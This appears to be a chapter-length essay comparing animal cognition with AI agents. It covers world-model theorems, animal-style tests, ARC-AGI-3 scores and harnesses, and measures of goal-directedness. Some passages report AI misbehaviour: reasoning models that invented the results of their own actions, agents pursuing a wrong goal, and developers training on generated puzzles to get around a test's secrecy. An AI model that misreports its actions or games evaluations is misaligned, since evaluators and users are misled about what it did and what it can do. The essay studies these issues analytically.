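Training directly adjusts the network that chooses the actions, whereas selection changes genes, which help to build a brain that goes on learning. Langosco's agents learned nothing more after training ended. The red squirrels that Eibl-Eibesfeldt studied inherited a few movements, then took weeks to work out how to split a hazelnut. A squirrel that spent long enough on a bare floor might learn to stop burying nuts there, but a frozen CoinRun agent would keep running past the coin.

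A squirrel must store food, climb, find mates and escape from hawks with the same brain, so selection has favoured many abilities. The CoinRun agent got a reward only for reaching the coin. The same failure on one task is therefore much stronger evidence of narrowness in the agent than in the squirrel.

CoinRun's designer wanted the agent to get the coin, so it makes literal sense to say that the agent learned the wrong goal. The designer can also change the training levels. Nobody intended squirrels to hide nuts or to have as many descendants as possible. A biologist can say what selection favoured, but a squirrel that scratches at a bare floor isn't failing to do what anyone intended.

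## When does success prove that an agent has a world model?

Researchers found a representation of the board inside the Othello network by examining its activations, but nobody can examine a squirrel's brain in that much detail. Several recent theorems give conditions under which an agent's performance alone guarantees that it has a world model. These conditions require success at a variety of goals that take several steps, so even perfect performance at a single goal may not be enough.

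### Two early positions

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way, without randomising. This is much weaker than the title's suggestion that any animal or machine that controls its surroundings well must have a model of them.

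To see why, suppose a regulator in a cold room tosses a coin between two heater settings, one of which brings the room to 20 degrees and the other to 21. The result is uncertain by one bit. If the regulator always picks the same setting, the uncertainty disappears. The regulator then follows a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation, and this rule is what the theorem calls a "model". But the rule might assign the same action to every situation. Someone who always keeps a lid on a barrel regulates the water level perfectly, even though the rule "keep the lid on" contains no information about the weather.

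The roboticist Rodney Brooks took roughly the opposite position in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that keep sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations. Portia spiders fit this view, since a spider doesn't need a map of its detour if it can keep looking for horizontal lines. Beavers fit it too, since a beaver that builds wherever it hears running water can keep its pond full without predicting what a leak would do. Both animals can keep sensing information that they would otherwise have to store.

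Richens and colleagues acknowledge that model-free agents have since learned a wide range of tasks, which seems to favour Brooks. But some of these agents turned out to have world models that nobody had designed. The theorems address whether such agents needed world models.

### One goal in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares and has to reach the right-hand end. Each attempt to move right succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving left takes it further away, so its best policy is to go right every time.

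This policy is best whether p is 0.9 and the trip takes 2.2 moves on average, or p is 0.01 and the trip takes 200. The agent gets there eventually as long as p is above zero. It chooses "right" every time, so someone who watched only its choices would learn nothing about p. The agent doesn't need to know p either, so its success is no evidence that it could predict how often a move will work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes a similar corridor with a more revealing goal. Here, left and right moves have different chances of success, and a successful step outwards from either end takes the agent back to the middle. The agent has to reach one of the ends and then be back in the middle exactly one move later. It will eventually reach an end, so its success depends only on the last move. If it always moves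 in the same direction, its chance of meeting the goal is therefore the chance that a single move in that direction works.

Suppose that going left works 60% of the time and going right works 80%. The best agent goes right, and from this an observer can infer that right is at least as reliable as left, but not how reliable either is. An agent that went left would succeed three-quarters as often as the best one. If the standard of competence were loose enough to count that agent as competent, an observer couldn't tell from a competent agent's choice even which direction is more reliable.

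### Bets that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues get from an order to a number by using goals that turn the agent's first action into a bet. To find out what an agent's choices reveal about moving right from the middle square, one could give it this goal:

1. Press button A or button B.
2. Try to move right from the middle square ten times, coming back to the middle after each attempt.
3. If you pressed A, at most k of the attempts must have succeeded. If you pressed B, more than k must have succeeded.

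After placing its bet, the agent can only carry out the attempts, because nothing it does changes how often they work. A competent agent therefore bets on the more likely result. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, the bets look like this:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
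| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

The agent switches from B to A when k reaches 7, which suggests that the move works about seven times in ten. An optimal agent would switch there if the probability were anywhere between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to about 0.694 to 0.704. Repeating this for every combination of starting state, action and next state gives a full table of what each action leads to and how often. That table is a world model, and anyone who can give the agent these goals can recover it from the agent's choices.

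The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues define its failure rate as the fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least 90% as likely to win as the better one. The two bets aren't that close in any row of the table, so this agent also switches at 7. At k = 7, the worse bet has a 38% chance of winning, which is just over 60% of the better bet's 62%, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could choose it and switch at 8 instead.

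### The theorem and its error bound

Theorem 1 covers any agent whose failure rate is at most d on all goals made up of at most n sub-goals. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, and the error of that estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Each attempt in the betting goal counts as two sub-goals, because the agent has to make the move and then get a certain result, and the opening bet adds one more. Five attempts therefore make 11 sub-goals, and 50 attempts make 101. For a move that works half the time, the largest possible errors are:

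| Failure rate | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

With an error of up to 0.71, we might learn nothing from the agent's choices. But in the right-hand column, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have quite an accurate model, if it does that well on every goal with up to 1,001 sub-goals.

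For a rare event, the bound can be larger than the event's probability. If the probability is 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, so an agent could meet this standard while treating the event as impossible.

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the complete state of its environment, but it assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what it is made of. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Many realistic settings violate at least one of these conditions. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so the agent cannot return to any state in which the box was elsewhere.

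As stated, the theorem requires competence at every goal up to a certain length, which is an enormous number of goals. But Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only a small family of bets like the ones above, which makes the requirement much weaker. The goals have to be ones for which the best choice depends on how likely something is. An agent could be good at twenty goals like reaching the end of the corridor and reveal nothing about whether it has a world model.

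### Recovering a model from choices alone

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then asked each agent to choose between goals. Their procedure had access only to these choices, and it used a simpler kind of bet, on whether a run of successes or a run of failures was more likely.

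| Longest goals used | Average error after 500 steps of training | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about any of them. Still, the recovered models were fairly accurate when the agents had enough experience, and their errors shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging because real agents are also likely to be good at most goals and fail completely at a few.

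However, the experiment doesn't test the theorem's most interesting implication, because these agents were planners. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to work out its bets, so finding a model in it is unsurprising. A model-free agent that had learned to meet the same goals would have been a more demanding test. The method also requires several bets for each combination of state, action and next state, and even this small environment has 2,000 combinations.

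### Goals for the next step, and single goals

Theorem 2 is about goals that the agent must meet on its next step. Even if an agent chooses perfectly for every such goal, its choices don't constrain any of the transition probabilities. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so no set of choices can rule out any value.

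An agent whose goal is to be one square to the right after its next action only needs to identify the action most likely to get it there, whether that action works 90% of the time or 9%. An agent that can do this for every possible target has some information about what its actions do. But identifying the best action for each target isn't enough to predict what will happen, or to weigh one risky sequence of actions against another.

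Neither theorem covers a single fixed goal many steps away. Theorem 1 requires competence at many goals, and Theorem 2 applies only to next-step goals. Some long-range goals require no model, as the first corridor shows. Others require the agent to get a comparison right, as in the corridor where it has to return from an end in one move. A game like chess may require many comparisons, but the theorems don't show how many, or whether they amount to a model. Researchers can therefore conclude little from them about AlphaZero, the CoinRun agents or most other systems trained on one objective. To find out whether such a system has a model, they have to look inside it or change its surroundings.

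### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Cifuentes extends Theorem 1 to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. Such an agent has to favour the better bet whenever the two are far enough apart, so the probability can again be estimated from the point at which its preference switches. The result doesn't hold at a failure rate of one half, because an agent could then toss a coin before every bet. It would win half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would provide no information about the probability. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that never randomise. For a move that works half the time, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts, the largest possible error is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

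Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose that a move works 70% of the time, and the agent can bet either that it will work several times in a row or that it will fail on a single try. The chance of three successes in a row is 34%, higher than the 30% chance of a failure, but the chance of four in a row is only 24%. If an agent prefers to bet on three successes over a failure, and on a failure over four successes, those two choices reveal that the move's probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

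The extension to agents that see only part of their surroundings is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomising agents still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because only the bet requires knowledge. The agent has no time limit, so after placing its bet it can wander at random until it has made all the attempts. The goal also refers to what really happens, whether or not the agent can see it, so the agent may succeed without ever finding out.

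Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains how to avoid it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world. Rewarding speed might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to carry out the attempts. These qualifications matter for animals, which usually have limited time and can hardly pursue goals they cannot detect.

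### Average success and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well on average rather than be competent at every goal. The argument depends on how much success an agent loses by betting on the less likely result. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that always takes the wrong side loses three-quarters of its possible success. So if its success on bets like these is only 3% below the best possible, it takes the wrong side at most 4% of the time. On a bet of 51% against 49%, it could take the wrong side every time and lose only about 4%. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to know which result is more likely when the difference is large, but not when it is small.

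Nayebi applies the same reasoning to memory. Suppose an agent can reach the same view by two routes. After one route, a certain action leads to food 80% of the time, and after the other, only 20%. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both routes, it has to bet the same way on whether the action will lead to food, so on average it wins half its bets when it could have won 80%. If it wins clearly more than half, something in its memory must distinguish the two histories. Unlike Cifuentes's version, this one refers only to what the agent can observe.

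Ordinary bets of this kind show only whether a probability is above or below 50%, so an agent might bet the same way on a result with a probability of 60% as on one with a probability of 90%. To measure the probability more precisely, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the uncertain result and a lottery with known odds. If the lottery's chance of winning rises in ten steps from 5% to 95%, the point at which a perfect agent switches to the lottery gives the probability to within 5 percentage points.

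Some knowledge can't be recovered even from perfect choices. Suppose two patches each contain a nut half the time, and an animal can dig in only one before both disappear. In one world exactly one patch always has a nut, and in another either both do or neither does. Wherever it digs, the animal finds a nut half the time in either world, so the same choices are best in both. But an animal that finds nothing in the left patch would have found a nut in the right patch in the first world and not in the second. Nayebi proves that recovering the answer to this kind of "what if" question generally requires further assumptions.

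An agent can also do well on average because the tests are too easy. If "more than k" wins almost every bet, an agent that always chooses it needs no model. Nayebi rules this out by requiring that each side of the bet be clearly right some of the time. In general, success can only require an agent to make the distinctions that the tests depend on.

### Models in pieces

No animal or machine is competent at everything, and two groups have worked out what uneven competence implies. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first proves that competence must be uneven in any imperfect agent without memory. Given any failure rate below 100%, such an agent will do worse than that rate on some sufficiently long goal. This is plausible because small shortfalls can compound. An agent that is 99% as good as possible at each of 100 independent steps is only 37% as good as possible at completing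 all of them.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its choices reveal the transition's probability, however badly it does on others. With a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error for a transition that succeeds half the time is at most about 0.04. Theorem 1 gives a looser bound of 0.07, but that bound keeps shrinking with more attempts, while the new one never falls below 0.03. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's choices fit a probability the examiner already knows, but it is less useful when nobody knows that probability.

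Their motivating example is a program that shops online. Its success may depend on a few steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. The program could complete the purchase even if its model of the rest of the website were completely wrong.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the model in a different way, by considering only affordances, the actions that reliably do what the agent intends in a given situation. Grasping a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block but not for one across the room. An agent that does well on most long tasks built from such actions must have a model of those actions but may know nothing about the others. If its chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible on at least 95% of tasks with up to 100 steps, the chance that the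 recovered probability for one of these actions is wrong by more than about 0.11 is below 3%.

They also tested whether a partial model is useful for planning. A language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and a search used these predictions to look for a way to bring the blocks together. When the search considered every action, it never brought three blocks together within ten steps. When the language model first listed the actions that seemed possible and the search considered only those, it needed five steps on average. They ran each version only four times, and the experiment doesn't test the theorem, since they used the language model as a world model from the start. But it shows that an agent may plan better if it ignores most of its possible actions.

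### Adapting to a changed world

In all these theorems, the goals vary while the world stays the same. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier studied the reverse case, proving in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what affects what.

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose damp soil and rotten nuts always go together. A squirrel choosing where to dig only needs to know that they do, whether it is looking for sound nuts or for the grubs in rotten ones. But if an experimenter waters a dry patch, the squirrel needs to know whether damp makes nuts rot. If rotting nuts make the soil damp instead, the nuts under the watered patch are still good. Before the watering, the squirrel would have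 been equally successful whichever one caused the other.

This helps explain why some trained agents fail when their game changes, as most of the Pong agents did when their opponent stood still. A narrow optimiser whose world never changes needs a causal model even less than it needs an ordinary one.

### Information that an agent may never use

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

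Suppose an agent stores its bets on the ten attempts in the corridor in a lookup table, with B for every k up to 6 and A from 7 onwards. Anyone who reads the whole table can work out that the move succeeds about 70% of the time. But the agent reads only one entry for each goal, and the number 0.7 doesn't appear anywhere in the table. A big enough collection of such tables would satisfy Theorem 1, although the agent would never predict anything.

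By the definition used here, the lists still count as a world model, which is a weaker claim than the title *General agents contain world models* might suggest. An experimenter who could change the agent's memory might be able to tell whether it uses a list or a single estimate. If one stored estimate of 0.7 determined all the bets, changing it to 0.3 would change several of them at once, whereas changing one entry in a list would leave the rest as they were. No list could cover every goal in a complicated environment, so a very general agent probably does compute its choices from something more compact. However, this argument is about storage and is not part of the theorem.

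The theorem doesn't show where the information came from, either. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" its model, but the proof would be the same if programmers or natural selection had supplied it.

The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an excellent world model but poor planning would do badly on the goals, so its choices might reveal little about that model. Researchers could still find the model by inspecting the agent's network.

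The theorems count against Brooks's position only if it is read strongly, to mean that an agent could become competent at a wide range of long tasks without acquiring, in some form, information about what its actions lead to. They are compatible with agents that have no explicit map or simulation, and with the idea that simple creatures can rely on the world instead of a model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Within their assumptions, that seems right if "model-free" means having no information about what one's actions lead to. It would be wrong if it meant that nobody can train a general agent by model-free methods, because the theorem places no limits on training.

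### What this means for an animal that stores food

A squirrel that buries every nut it can't eat resembles the agent that always goes right. In the earlier example of the rodent and its winter store, storing another nut was worthwhile if the chance of needing it was above 1 in 30, so storing it was the best choice whether that chance was 4% or 100%. A biologist who saw the rodent store the nut could infer at most that the chance was above 1 in 30, and only by assuming that the rodent chose well.

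Squirrels pursue many other goals, but that isn't enough to meet the theorem's demand for variety, because each goal could have its own routine. A squirrel would also have to make good choices between different goals that depend on the same facts, such as how long a buried nut lasts. Its surroundings also fail to meet several of the theorem's assumptions, since seasons change, much of the forest is out of sight, and a squirrel that starves can't go back and try again. Squirrels may still have a world model, but Theorem 1 can't prove that they do.

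The result about memory is more useful. The scrub-jays that had learned that worms decay searched for a different food after 124 hours than after 4, although the tray of sand looked the same. If nothing outside the bird revealed how much time had passed, some difference in its memory must have guided the choice. The experimenters had already inferred this, and Nayebi's theorem gives a precise reason for the inference.

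An experimenter could take this further by letting a jay choose between its own cache and a feeder that it knows gives food on a certain share of visits. If the jay preferred the cache to a feeder that gave food 35% of the time but not to one that gave food 45% of the time, it would apparently put the chance of finding good food in the cache at around 40%. To rule out habit, the experimenter would need to test the bird after a delay it had never experienced, or change what it knew about food it had already hidden, as in the experiment with crickets.

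Even a clear result would be evidence for only part of a world model. The jay might know how long crickets last but not what happens to food in a flooded tray. Baerends's wasps combine good memory with rigid repetition, which looks inconsistent only if a model has to cover everything an animal deals with.

Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have acquired world models because they faced either-or choices that they had to get right the first time, perhaps because a mistake could kill them. They offer this as a simpler explanation than uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives. The theorem can't show that this happened, because an animal's ancestors might have faced a few dangerous choices repeatedly, and selection could then have supplied a good routine for each.

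## How do AI systems do on unfamiliar tasks and on tests made for animals?

The theorems about world models apply to agents that succeed at a wide variety of goals. Researchers have to test a real system on tasks that nobody has prepared it for to find out how wide its range is. Chollet views intelligence as efficient learning, and on that view a system's success at a practised task may be due only to practice.

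Researchers who show a wild squirrel a new puzzle box can be fairly sure that it has never seen one before. They can't be sure with a model trained on much of the internet, because its training data may include the test, its answers or something very similar. Keeping the questions secret helps, but not if published examples closely resemble them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could get around the secrecy. A model generates more puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the secret ones contain little that is new to the model.

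The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this has happened to its two earlier sets of coloured-grid puzzles, either accidentally or deliberately. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but didn't mention the test's name or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model's training included the puzzle format, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised any answers.

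### A virtual laboratory for animal tests

Animal experiments are one source of tasks that AI developers have not usually trained for. Researchers can recreate these experiments in the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena. The agent is a ball in a square space 40 times its width. Green and yellow spheres serve as food, red zones end the attempt with a penalty, and the reward shrinks as time passes. In one test of memory for hidden objects, the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall. In another test, the agent can push either of two blocks towards the food, but one of them would knock the food into a red zone. In a third, the agent must use a U-shaped block to pull food out of a red zone.

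*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes tests made for animals as a natural stepping stone towards more human-like intelligence, because many animals can pass them and AI systems find them difficult. The 2019 competition attracted more than 60 entrants, who had to submit agents without seeing the 900 tests. The tests cover ten levels, from fetching food in an empty arena to using tools.

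*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2022) compared the best of these agents with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tests. The children did significantly better overall. However, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) shows that the top two agents beat the children at fetching food and roughly matched them at choosing between rewards. The agents thus did well on the part of the test most like ordinary reinforcement learning. Three levels, which covered hidden objects, quantities, and cause and effect, were hard for the children too.

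Voudouris and colleagues also trained Dreamer-v3, a system that learns a model of its surroundings and had done very well in the video game Minecraft. They let it practise on one version of each of the 300 basic tests, an advantage the competitors never had. It would still have placed only 25th out of 64. An agent that followed a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any food it detected, would have placed 27th. More training or a better order of training tasks might have helped Dreamer-v3, but its ability to learn a world model wasn't enough for it to do well across a wide range of tests.

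*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models in the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of what the agent could see and replied with short commands, such as "Turn(90)" or "Go(5)". It could also write down its thoughts. Without special training for the arena, the models completed some of the same 40 tests but did worse than the children.

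Steering may have caused part of the difficulty. The models got no new picture until a series of commands had finished, and the ball's momentum carried it further than the commands specified. A model could therefore locate the food exactly and still roll past it. These models are also two years older than the strongest current ones, so their results are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

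### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model to win but doesn't explain what winning consists of, what the objects are or what the controls do. In one public game, for instance, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a certain colour and which must differ from it, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains. The player has to discover this by clicking on things. (Working out what counts as winning is different from considering whether winning is worthwhile, which the games don't test.)

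To make the games unfamiliar, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and similarities to existing video games. They also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level completed,

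level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first attempt. A player who needs twice as many gets 25% for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Players who beat the baseline get a small bonus, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who finishes only the first three levels, with twice the baseline number of actions on each, gets 25% × 6/15, or 10%.

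The best model at the release was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best score first reported as 0.37%, by a different model. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, and a model that finishes a level right at that limit scores 4% for it. An agent that did this on the first level of every five-level game and completed no others would score about 0.27% overall.

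Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, beating the previous record of 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) still reported both figures at the end of October.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

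A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is software that passes the model each screen, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries.

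OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, as it stood in July, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from the record of moves and its brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. If each grid cell takes one character, about 43 screens would reach that limit, and people need around 50 actions for one of the longer public levels. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

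ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison takes the best figure from each column. With the effort held at "max", memory raises the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Oddly, Astra does better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

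TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW concludes that the scaffolding, the software around the model, contributed more to the score than the reasoning did. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

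The title overstates a fair warning. With much the same memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. Astra scored much higher on the private games without those features. The adapter lets the model remember what it has already worked out, but doesn't seem to supply any knowledge of how to play.

But a harness can contain such knowledge. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. According to the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without it and 97.1% with it on a variant of one game, but 0% either way on another game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* later quoted Chollet as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use.

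The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Few people would do well at an unfamiliar game if they forgot all their reasoning after every turn.

### How Astra compares with people

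In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a strong model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates from the public game logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI's own models were taking the test, but its estimate fits the way the foundation selected the games.

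Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within a game but ignores what the player learned earlier, and Chollet's definition of intelligence requires both. Astra's earlier experience includes an enormous amount of text and perhaps many similar puzzles. Its 99.9% run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt.

Astra's notes are some of the clearest evidence that it forms a world model of each game. It invented a compact notation for recording where objects were, which controls moved them and which moves it planned next. In the Standard harness, most of what it learned from earlier turns could influence its later moves only through these notes, so they almost certainly affected how it played. Another harness let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict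 how the patrols would move, and a third to check those predictions against what happened. Researchers can read these models directly, whereas they needed probes to find the board inside the Othello network.

### Ability that a model doesn't use

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their measure is

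goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model with little skill scores 1 if it uses all the skill it has, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues' score, by contrast, doesn't separate a lack of skill from a failure to use it.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. For a block 9 cm high, the typical error was 0.9 cm, and averaging nine measurements would reduce it to 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to measure a block. They then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as accurately while building.

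Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 16.8 cm, and its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about them.

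It is less clear that the models lacked motivation. Their developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that cuts its measurements short may be pursuing that goal instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only models available by early 2025 and left out those that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions. Newer models may behave quite differently. People also sometimes hold back effort. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded the sessions of some human testers who had rushed through the games, apparently because they misunderstood the payment terms.

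*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one language model agent coped well when its surroundings changed without becoming harder, and when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. Things that looked like goals but had nothing to do with its task could still affect its behaviour.

Even a model that always tries its best may be unreliable on long tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in any minute of work, and it completes half of all hour-long tasks. It would then complete 80% of 19-minute tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute. Someone who watched it complete an hour-long task could easily overestimate what it can be trusted to do. The calculation assumes that the agent never notices and corrects its mistakes. An agent that did could complete much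 longer tasks.

### General ability or a very large stock of skills

The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% in six months might mean that models have become much better at handling new situations. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calls it a "meaningful step change" both in solving new environments and in how efficiently the model learns to do so. Or the models might have acquired a very large number of skills, including some for this kind of game, and better software for using them.

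The results of Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, give some support to the second reading. The Decoder reports results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning created. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common elements, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it recognised the type of game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

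Astra came later still, so similar training could have helped it too. But it solved almost all of 55 private games that their designers had tried to make different from the public games and from one another, and ready-made solutions are unlikely to cover them all. If skills explain the result, they must be fairly general, such as recognising symmetry or predicting a moving guard, and Astra must have combined them as it played. People probably handle most new games similarly, so the two readings are closer than they sound. They differ mainly on how unfamiliar a task can become before performance collapses.

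Several results would help to settle it:

| Test | Result that would favour general ability | Result that would favour a stock of skills |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of test that appears after a model's training has ended | The model does well at once | It does badly, and later models do well once examples are public |
| Familiar game elements combined under unusual rules | The score falls only slightly | The score falls sharply, as with Opus 5 on Witness |
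| The same memory features for an older model | The older model stays far behind | The older model nearly catches up |
| The same games with and without the rules supplied | The model does almost as well without them | It plays well only when it knows the rules |

OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is already a partial result for the third test, and it is evidence against the idea that memory features explain most of Astra's success. *DiG-bench* (2026) applies the fourth comparison to a set of text games.

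Even the best results on these tests would cover only a narrow kind of environment. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness. Animal tests would add moving bodies, hidden objects and a view of only part of the surroundings. The original 900 animal tests have been public for years, so a fair test of a current model would need new ones, along with controls that don't make it overshoot the food.

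## Can an agent be dangerously capable and never question its goal?

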